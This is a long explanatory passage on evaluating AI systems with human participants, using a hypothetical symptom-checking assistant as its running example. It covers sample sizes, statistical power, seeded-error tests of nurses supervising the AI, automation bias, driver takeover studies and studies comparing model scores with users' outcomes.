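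Suppose ten volunteers try the symptom assistant, and the tester notes each problem once for every volunteer who has it. The notes contain 40 observations of 18 different problems, 8 of which affected only one volunteer each. An estimated 8 ÷ 40, or 20%, of the problems the next volunteer has should therefore be new. Volunteers average four problems each, so the tester should expect 0.8 new problems in the next session.

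If the tester set aside one of the 40 observations at random, it would show a problem missing from the other 39 only if that problem had been seen just once. This is true of 8 observations, so the chance is 8 in 40. The next observation should reveal a new problem about as often.

In the office package that Nielsen and Landauer analysed, fifteen users found 145 problems, but 76 of these appeared with only one user. Each user ran into about 16% of the problems, which makes roughly 350 observations. By the Good-Turing estimate, 76 ÷ 350, or 22%, of the problems a sixteenth user ran into would be new, which is about five problems. The fitted curve puts the total at 166 problems, leaving 21 to find, of which the next user would find only two or three. The curve treats every problem as equally easy to find, so it underestimates how many rare ones remain.

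Neither method is precise after a few sessions. Nielsen and Landauer's estimates of the total number of problems had a standard deviation of 21% of the observed total when based on four people, and 5% when based on ten. The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how testers decide whether two volunteers had the same problem. If they record every misunderstanding separately, almost every problem appears only once and the estimate is high.

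The estimate measures how often people will meet new problems, not how serious they are, so a product with a low estimate can still be unsafe. Even a deadly flaw adds almost nothing to the estimate if it affects one user in 10,000.

### Why 20 sessions with one person don't count as 20

Recruiting people is expensive, so testers often ask each volunteer to do several sessions. But sessions with the same person are not independent. Someone who takes "severe" to mean "unbearable" in one session will probably do so in the next.

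Statisticians measure how alike one person's sessions are with the *within-person correlation*. It is 0 if one session gives no information about how the same person's other sessions will go, and 1 if all of a person's sessions are alike. With *m* sessions per person and a correlation of *r*, testers divide the total number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* to get the equivalent number of independent sessions. For 100 people with 20 sessions each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 2,000 sessions are equivalent to about 417 independent ones.

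Extra sessions with the same people soon add little. Five sessions with each of the 100 people would be as informative as 278 independent sessions, and no number of sessions with them could be more informative than 500 independent ones. The company would learn as much from 417 people with one session each as from the 2,000 sessions.

Ignoring the correlation makes a product look safer than the evidence supports. If none of the 2,000 sessions ended in failure, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, while treating them as 417 independent sessions would give about 0.7%. Even the 0.7% is rough, because a test without failures can't be used to estimate how strongly failures cluster within people. Counting people is safer. If none of the 100 people failed in any of their 20 sessions, at most 3% of users would fail at least once in 20 such sessions,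 and the failure rate per session would also be at most 3%.

Repetition can also change how people behave. By the third card describing an emergency, a volunteer expects another one. FDA recommends a single session for defibrillators intended for public use, because users get only one attempt in a real emergency. It accepts repeated sessions for devices that people use often and need practice with. For the symptom assistant, each volunteer's first emergency is the most informative, so the company should report those results separately.

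### Whom to recruit

FDA treats groups of users as distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or if they differ in a way that would probably affect how they use it. Age, literacy, disability and professional training can all matter. If the symptom company decides that people with limited English, people with poor eyesight and everyone else are distinct groups, it needs at least 45 participants.

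Nielsen (2000) recommends far fewer for ordinary usability tests: three or four people per group when there are two groups, and three per group when there are more. Nielsen argues that different groups run into many of the same problems, so each group adds to what the others reveal. This overlap helps find shared problems, but a company that needs evidence about a vulnerable group can't rely on it, because some problems may affect only that group. If a problem affects 31% of one group and nobody else, testing three people from that group gives a 67% chance of seeing it. If it affects only 5% of the group, the chance falls to 14%.

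Some of the most important users are also the hardest to recruit. When a condition can limit patients' abilities, FDA recommends including people with a representative range of those limitations. Diabetes, for example, can damage eyesight and nerves, which affects how someone uses a glucose meter. If the manufacturer decides not to design for such people, the label should state what abilities a user needs. For the symptom assistant, the company might recruit people who have had a heart attack or have severe asthma. They shouldn't make up the whole sample, since they may recognize the symptoms faster than someone having them for the first time. Reading about a heart attack could also distress them, so they need to be able to stop at any point.

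People who regularly take part in paid studies could have the opposite effect and make the assistant look safer than it is. FDA warns that participants in early tests may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful". Someone who does several studies a week has learned to read every line and may suspect that a card about mild indigestion really describes a heart attack. The company can ask how many studies people have done recently, limit the share of frequent participants and recruit through doctors' surgeries and libraries. It can then check whether newcomers make more mistakes. Its own employees shouldn't take part, because FDA regards them as a source of bias except in the rare cases where all users work for the manufacturer.

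### Comparing the assistant with what people do now

Some people with emergencies already stay at home after searching the web or asking a relative. To find out whether the assistant makes this more or less common, the company needs a *control group* of volunteers who get the same cards but use whatever they normally would at home, as in a randomized study of chatbot users. The company should assign volunteers to the two groups at random. If volunteers chose their own group, those who picked the assistant might be younger or more confident, and the company could mistake the effects of that difference for effects of the product.

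The groups also have to be large enough. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The numbers rise quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Stay at home without the assistant | Stay at home with it | People needed in each group |
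|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 20% | 15% | About 900 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | About 23,500 |

With 15 people per group, the company would have at best about a one-in-ten chance of detecting even the first difference. A study that small will probably find "no significant difference" whether or not the assistant helps, so that result wouldn't support a claim that the two are equally safe. To support that claim, the company has to decide in advance how much worse the assistant can acceptably be, then run a study large enough to rule out anything beyond that margin. If 10% stay at home in both groups and the margin is five percentage points, this takes about 450 people per group for 80% power and a 95% upper bound on the difference.

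### Fixing the analysis before the first session

Before it sees any results, the company should write down its main outcome, the number of participants, its reasons for excluding anyone and its rule for stopping. The FDA similarly tells manufacturers to define successful performance of each task before testing. For the assistant, this means deciding beforehand how to count a volunteer who says, "I'd ring my daughter first."

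Without such a plan, chance findings are hard to avoid. If the company compares the two groups on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The company also raises its risk of a false alarm, from 5% to about 14%, if it checks the same outcome five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the difference appears significant. Sequential designs allow early stopping by setting a stricter threshold for each check, but the company has to choose the thresholds in advance.

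The plan should also cover errors that testers want to discount. FDA lets manufacturers label an error a *test artifact* if interviews show that unrealistic test conditions caused it. A team that wants its product to pass may use that label too readily, so someone outside the team should apply it, ideally without knowing which group the volunteer was in. FDA warns that many artifacts may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating.

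Finally, the plan should cover what happens after a repair. If the twelfth volunteer stays at home and the company rewrites the advice, the count has to start again with new people, because the first 11 results apply to the old version. Even then, repeated testing can produce a clean result by luck. If 5% of users would stay at home and none of the repairs helps, a test with 59 people has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten such tests finds none is 39%. The company should therefore report every round of testing, including the ones that failed.

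## Testing whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Suppose the symptom company finds that its assistant wrongly advises staying at home in 2% of emergencies, 20 times what its target allows. It could hire nurses to read every conversation and correct the advice before the user sees it. Even if users always followed the final advice, the company would meet its target only if the nurses caught more than 95% of these errors.

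Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee that they will catch the machine's mistakes. US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote a US delegation's remark that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve each strike exercises little or no judgement. The company therefore has to measure how many errors its nurses catch.

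### How many errors get through

The result depends on three rates. Call the machine's error rate *e*, the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects *c*, and the share of correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly changes *o*. The error rate of the human-machine system is then

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*

Helmer and colleagues point out that a machine with 95% reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90% if people struggle to fix its errors. They give no catch rates, but invented ones show how this can happen:

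| Machine is right | Supervisor catches | Supervisor wrongly changes | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 20% of errors | No correct outputs | 4% |
| 90% of the time | 80% of errors | No correct outputs | 2% |
| 90% of the time | 80% of errors | 3% of correct outputs | 4.7% |

This machine produces nine correct outputs for every error, so wrongly changing even 3% of the correct outputs more than doubles the final error rate. A test that contains only errors would not measure this effect.

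The formula works only if *c* is the share of the machine's actual errors that supervisors catch. A tester who measures *c* on a general mix of cases will usually overestimate it, because cases that confuse the machine often confuse people too.

For example, suppose 90% of cases are easy. On these, the machine is wrong 1% of the time, and the supervisor would spot 95% of wrong answers. On the other 10%, the machine is wrong 20% of the time, and the supervisor would spot only 30% of wrong answers. Averaged over all cases, the machine's error rate is 2.9% and the supervisor's catch rate is 88.5%. Multiplying the 2.9% error rate by the 11.5% miss rate suggests that 0.33% of cases end in an uncaught error. But most of the machine's errors fall in the hard cases, so the true figure is 0.9 × 1% × 5% + 0.1 × 20% × 70%, or about 1.4%, which is more than four times as high.

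Real data show the same overlap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical literature and searches again if it hasn't found enough. They could then change their answer. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases. Before seeing CORA's answer, the physicians were wrong in 27% of the cases it got right and 48% of the 92 cases it got wrong. Physician and machine were both wrong in 44 cases, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

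### Automation bias and complacency

Supervisors can also miss errors they would have avoided working alone. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Complacency* is the tendency to check less carefully because the machine has been reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traces both to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have many other things to think about.

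Even experienced people can miss many of a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

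Experience mattered even more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study with nine readers and 20 brain scans. Sometimes the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. A company that tests its senior nurses and then hires beginners could badly overestimate how often its staff will catch the AI's mistakes.

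People trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which about 70% did. Physicians assigned advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those assigned error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

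Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of 7% among experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement 38 times, which is 7% of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. To learn how often wrong advice misleads people, testers should divide by only the cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 such cases, or 35%, whereas dividing by all 736 cases would have given 2%.

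### Planting known errors

Testers can measure catch rates directly with a *seeded-error test*, in which they plant known errors in the work a supervisor checks and count how many the supervisor catches. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) is a good model, although its radiologists were looking for cancers, not a machine's errors.

Researchers took 100 mammograms whose correct reading they knew, half of them with cancer, and gave them invented names and dates of birth. Over nine months, they slipped these into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted, and none reported recognizing one. The researchers blocked the planted cases from any official reading. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, the researchers revealed that the case was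 part of the study.

The symptom company could test its nurses in a similar way:

1. It collects dangerous replies that the assistant gave in earlier tests, and asks doctors to confirm that each one is wrong. Errors that testers invent may be easier to spot than real ones.
2. It mixes these into a queue of ordinary conversations, at a rate close to the one the nurses would meet in real work. The queue also contains correct replies to people with emergencies, so that a mention of chest pain doesn't give an error away.
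3. It gets the nurses' consent to tests of their work, but doesn't tell them when it will plant errors or how many. If some of the conversations are live, it makes sure that no planted reply can reach a user.
4. For each error, it records whether the nurse noticed it, what she did and how long she took. For each correct reply, it records whether she changed it, which gives the rate of false alarms.
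5. It reports the results for each nurse as well as the average, because one careless nurse could account for most of the misses.

The company should count an error as caught only if the nurse corrects it in time. A correction two hours after a stroke is too late for the user. People can also notice a problem and still follow the machine's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors categorized breast images while seeing wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate.

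### Why planted errors must be rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. This is called the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among experts. In normal work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, including the planted ones, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the later session was an experiment, but that would more plausibly have made them less careful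 than they were with patients they believed were real.

People flag more cases when targets are common, even if no one tells them so. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists reread 758 old mammograms without being told that half came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In the original screening, radiologists had called back 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. In the rereading, the figures were 81% and 33%, even though the new readers had less information about each woman.

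These radiologists flagged more women overall, including healthy ones. That fits the findings of *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else doesn't consistently change. How much more evidence they demand is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects, possibly because weaker results went unpublished.

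A test in which half the replies are wrong will therefore make the nurses look more vigilant than they would be at work. But realistic rates take a great deal of time. If 1% of conversations involve an emergency and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of those, the nurses will meet one dangerous error in 5,000 conversations. A nurse who reads 200 conversations a day would see one every 25 working days. The company's choices for a test with 100 errors look like this:

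| Errors in the queue | Conversations needed | Days of work for one nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 200 | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 500,000 | 2,500 |

The middle option would take ten nurses two working weeks. To show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 95% of such errors, they could miss at most one of the 100 planted errors. This calculation assumes that each planted error is an independent test, although each nurse sees about ten of them.

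One error in 200 is 25 times the real rate, so the result would probably be too optimistic. The company can get some idea of the bias by giving another group of nurses a queue with one error in 20. If that group catches a clearly larger share of the errors, the catch rate at one in 5,000 is probably lower than at one in 200. It is hard to say how much lower, because few of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in fewer than 1% of cases.

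The test should also give nurses no more feedback than they would get at work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

### Continuing to plant errors after release

Airports in many countries project images of guns and explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags, and tell screeners when they have spotted a fake. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airports mainly use this to train screeners and monitor them individually. It may also improve detection. In experiments where students searched for a letter among similar ones, adding extra targets helped them find the rare real ones, mainly those that resembled the added targets.

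So if the symptom company plants only missed heart attacks, the nurses may get no better at noticing missed sepsis. A catch rate measured with planted errors may also fall once the company stops planting them. If the company wants to rely on that catch rate after release, it should keep planting errors as often as it did during the test.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into simulated breast screening didn't find more cancers than having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier work, bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people disengage when targets are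 rare, in which case shorter shifts might help more than planted errors.

### Supervisors with seconds to act

Unlike a nurse, who can reread a conversation, the driver of a partly automated car may have only a few seconds to take over. Researchers test how drivers respond in *takeover studies*, where the automation reaches a limit and the driver has to steer or brake. One danger is that the driver isn't watching, as happened before an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, but even a driver who is watching may fail to prevent a crash.

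Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that seemed to drive itself very reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The drivers' own car neither braked nor warned them. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

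These drivers had received written instructions or classroom training. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) report in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* that the instructions explicitly mentioned objects in the lane as something the car might not handle. During the drive, reminders appeared whenever drivers looked away too much. The object was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, then hidden behind the leading vehicle until about three seconds before impact.

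Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference to how many crashed. Of the 30 drivers with this requirement, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. About half of those who crashed never tried to steer. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All 21 reported high trust in the automation, while none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. The drivers answered after the event, so the crash may have influenced what they said.

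The experiment took place on an empty track with a test leader in the car, so 28% isn't an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road. The result does show that neither gaze nor hand position is a safe substitute for measuring whether the driver acts in time. Delay matters even when people respond. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers began to avoid hazards later when the car steered itself than when they were driving, and had less time left before a collision.

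Takeover tests are also hard to repeat with the same person. Louw (2016) put 75 drivers through several events in a simulator and found that they adjusted where they looked as the events repeated. So each driver's first event is the most informative, as with the volunteers' emergency cards. A short test can't show whether months of relying on automation would weaken the driver's own skills.

### When people and machines do better together

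Checking a machine's work can still improve results. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong.

But CORA alone would have scored 87.5%. According to the published counts, the physicians got the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. They got the wrong answer in more than twice as many cases where CORA was right (67 of 644, or 10.4%), usually because they stuck with their own mistake. The formula then gives 12.5% × 66% + 87.5% × 10.4%, or about 17.4% errors, compared with 12.5% for CORA alone.

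That doesn't mean patients would be safer without the physicians. The questions came from public exam-style collections, which the model may have seen in training. A version of CORA built on Llama 4, which is from the same family as the model in the physician study, scored only 62% on open-ended questions from newer case reports, although the different format makes the scores hard to compare.

The physicians also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more willing to see support for CORA in the sources. Still, the difference is a good reason to give planted errors convincing explanations and citations,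 if the real system produces them.

Other trials with language models show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, and another in which physicians with access made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. In the two trials that showed an improvement, physicians with the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. A test of whether supervision adds anything therefore has to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases.

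Even then, the answer may depend on which errors matter most. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had radiologists read the same mammograms again six weeks later, this time with AI support. The radiologists took about 38% less time and called back 53 healthy women instead of 124. Their overall accuracy improved, but they found 23 fewer cancers: they missed 39 that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. The symptom company could face the same trade-off if its nurses sent fewer healthy people to hospital but missed more emergencies, so it needs to set a separate limit for each kind of error before the test begins.

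## How well controlled tests predict real use

In most of the tests described so far, nobody's health depends on the result. A volunteer reads a card about chest pain, or a nurse works through a queue with planted errors. The symptom company needs to predict what will happen when people with real chest pain use the assistant at home, and its prediction can be wrong in two ways.

People using a system may do better or worse than the system does alone. This difference is the *interaction gap*, and a company can measure it in a laboratory by giving volunteers the same cases it gives the system. People may also behave differently in a staged task than when something is at stake. This difference is the *staging gap*, and measuring it requires results from actual use. Psychologists call a test *ecologically valid* if people behave in it as they do in the setting it represents.

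### The same models with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the interaction gap with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia or a cold, and revised them until all three agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, each person should choose. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

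The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or the website of the NHS, Britain's health service. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, choosing one of the five options for each and naming the conditions behind that choice. Every group produced 600 responses.

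When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of their answers. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of theirs. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models, but fewer than half of its answers did.

The gap was much smaller for the decision about where to seek care, which matters more for missed emergencies. The models alone chose the right option 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users could be due to chance. The widely quoted drop from 95% to 34% therefore exaggerates how much good advice users wasted, because the models often chose the wrong option themselves.

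On this decision, the control group did about as well as the people with a chatbot. With 600 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgently the person needed care, which can lead to missed emergencies.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for these measurements. Those who used GPT-4o made no better decisions than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

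### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the right answer dropped out:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
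| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the share fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the final answer.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

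The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused too much on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One participant received part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as a sign that the model is inconsistent, but only one participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked about if the patient hadn't mentioned it.

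Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

These losses need different fixes. If the user never mentions the decisive symptom, the assistant should ask more questions. If the assistant gives the right advice but the user doesn't act on it, the assistant should offer fewer possibilities and say more plainly what to do. In each session, the company testing the symptom assistant should therefore record whether the volunteer mentioned the decisive symptom, whether the assistant gave the right advice, whether the volunteer could repeat that advice afterwards, and what the volunteer decided.

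### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

After designing their study with volunteers, Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests. A developer could use such a test in place of volunteers if it gave the same results.

The first was MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers picked out 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. The larger problem is that the two sets of scores were largely unrelated, so the exam didn't show which scenarios people would struggle with. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because there were only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding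 around the brain.

The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. It did this ten times for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated users did better than people on both questions, choosing the right option 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their answers also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten runs chose the right option or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed with one another.

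A simulator that is too optimistic could still be useful if it found the same scenarios difficult as people do. To check this, the researchers fitted a line through the scores for the ten scenarios, separately for each model. The slope of the line, or regression coefficient, gives the expected rise in people's score when the simulated score rises by one point:

| Model consulted | Choosing the right option | Naming a relevant condition |
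|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

A slope of 1 would mean that scores differed between scenarios as much for real users as for simulated ones, and a slope of 0 would mean that simulated scores did not help predict real ones. GPT-4o's slope of 0.33 means that real users scored about 33 points higher on scenarios that simulated users always got right than on scenarios that simulated users always got wrong, which makes the simulated scores a weak but useful predictor. For naming conditions, the slopes are all close to zero.

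The margins are wide because each line is fitted to only ten scenarios. For naming conditions with Command R+, a slope of 0.5 would also fit the results. The study tested only one simulator, with a short set of instructions. Others may do better, but a developer can find out only by comparing them with people.

### What the study leaves open

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will do better. The answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected from newer models suggest caution, because 60% of them left the user to check something before deciding whether to go to emergency care. The Oxford team has published its scenarios and conversations, so the symptom company could repeat the experiment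 with its own assistant. It should add some new scenarios, because the published ones may be in a recent model's training data.

The scoring may also have widened the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to be marked correct. A participant who had decided to go to hospital also had little reason to list every possible cause.

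It is harder to judge how the participants would have behaved if they had really been ill. They received £2.25 each and read about symptoms they didn't have. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment left out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. People sometimes assume that such differences make a staged test too optimistic, but each could work in either direction:

| Difference from a real emergency | Why people might do better in the test | Why they might do worse in the test |
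|---|---|---|
| The symptoms are on a card | Someone has already noticed them and put them into words | The volunteer can't answer a question the card doesn't cover |
| The volunteer isn't in danger | Fear, pain and denial don't interfere | They have less reason to ask a second question |
| The volunteer gets a fixed payment | They expect someone to check the answer | They want to finish quickly |
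| The decision is only a statement | Saying "I'd call an ambulance" costs nothing | No relative is there to insist that they go |

The study's figures are strong evidence that a model's score on its own can be far from its users' score, even when the users have plenty of time and a written list of symptoms. The figures aren't estimates of what happens to patients at home.

### When different tests of the same product disagree

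A pilot by NIST suggests that tests without people are not always too optimistic, so developers can't correct for the lack of people simply by lowering the scores. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organizations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three ways. In model testing, the application answered a short script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task. Annotators labelled 508 of the resulting conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

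NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk that the application's output isn't valid or reliable:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and the TV guide looked safer in the scripted test than when people used them, but the meal planner looked much worse in the test than in use. A developer who concluded from the first two that systems are less safe in use than in scripted tests would have been wrong about the meal planner.

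The scores aren't quite comparable, because the field score combines annotators' labels with users' opinions and covers more questions. But annotators answered five questions about both the scripted and the field conversations. Averaging only those five gives 0.7 in model testing and 2.1 in field testing for the travel planner, 2.3 and 2.9 for the TV guide, and 6.3 and 2.8 for the meal planner. The scores still differ in both directions, although the difference for the TV guide is now small.

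*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may perform poorly on single scripted prompts, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. Users' oversights can't be the main reason, because the annotators also gave the field conversations much lower risk scores. The script is a more likely cause. It had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one included a request for them "the more raw, the better".

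These numbers are too uncertain to show how large such disagreements usually are. Greenberg and colleagues had opinions from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and they warn that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. Red teamers also deliberately look for failures, so their tests aren't meant to predict ordinary use.

The ARIA pilot provides little evidence about the gap between staged and real use, because the field testers were assigned their tasks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) call the conditions "quasi-real world" in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*. Testers reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they cooked it or whether it made anyone ill.

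### What happened in clinics

In clinics, the surroundings can matter as much as the algorithm. Google researchers reported an early example in 2020, when they studied a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. The system had done very well on stored photographs, but nurses often had to take pictures in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the system rejected many of these as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

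A more recent study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), examined a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. Whenever a clinician completes part of a patient's record, GPT-4o checks it for mistakes. The clinician sees a green tick if there are no concerns, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red warning that they have to acknowledge before continuing.

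Penda's staff found several problems before release. In an early version, acknowledging one red warning could trigger another, leaving the clinician stuck in a loop of pop-ups. Another version showed nothing when there was no concern, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The team fixed the loop and added the green tick.

Other problems appeared only in the clinics. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice often came too late. The team discovered this by watching them work. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left problems uncorrected in only slightly fewer visits than the comparison group, for whom the tool logged warnings without showing them (*shadow mode*). Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left a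 red warning unresolved.

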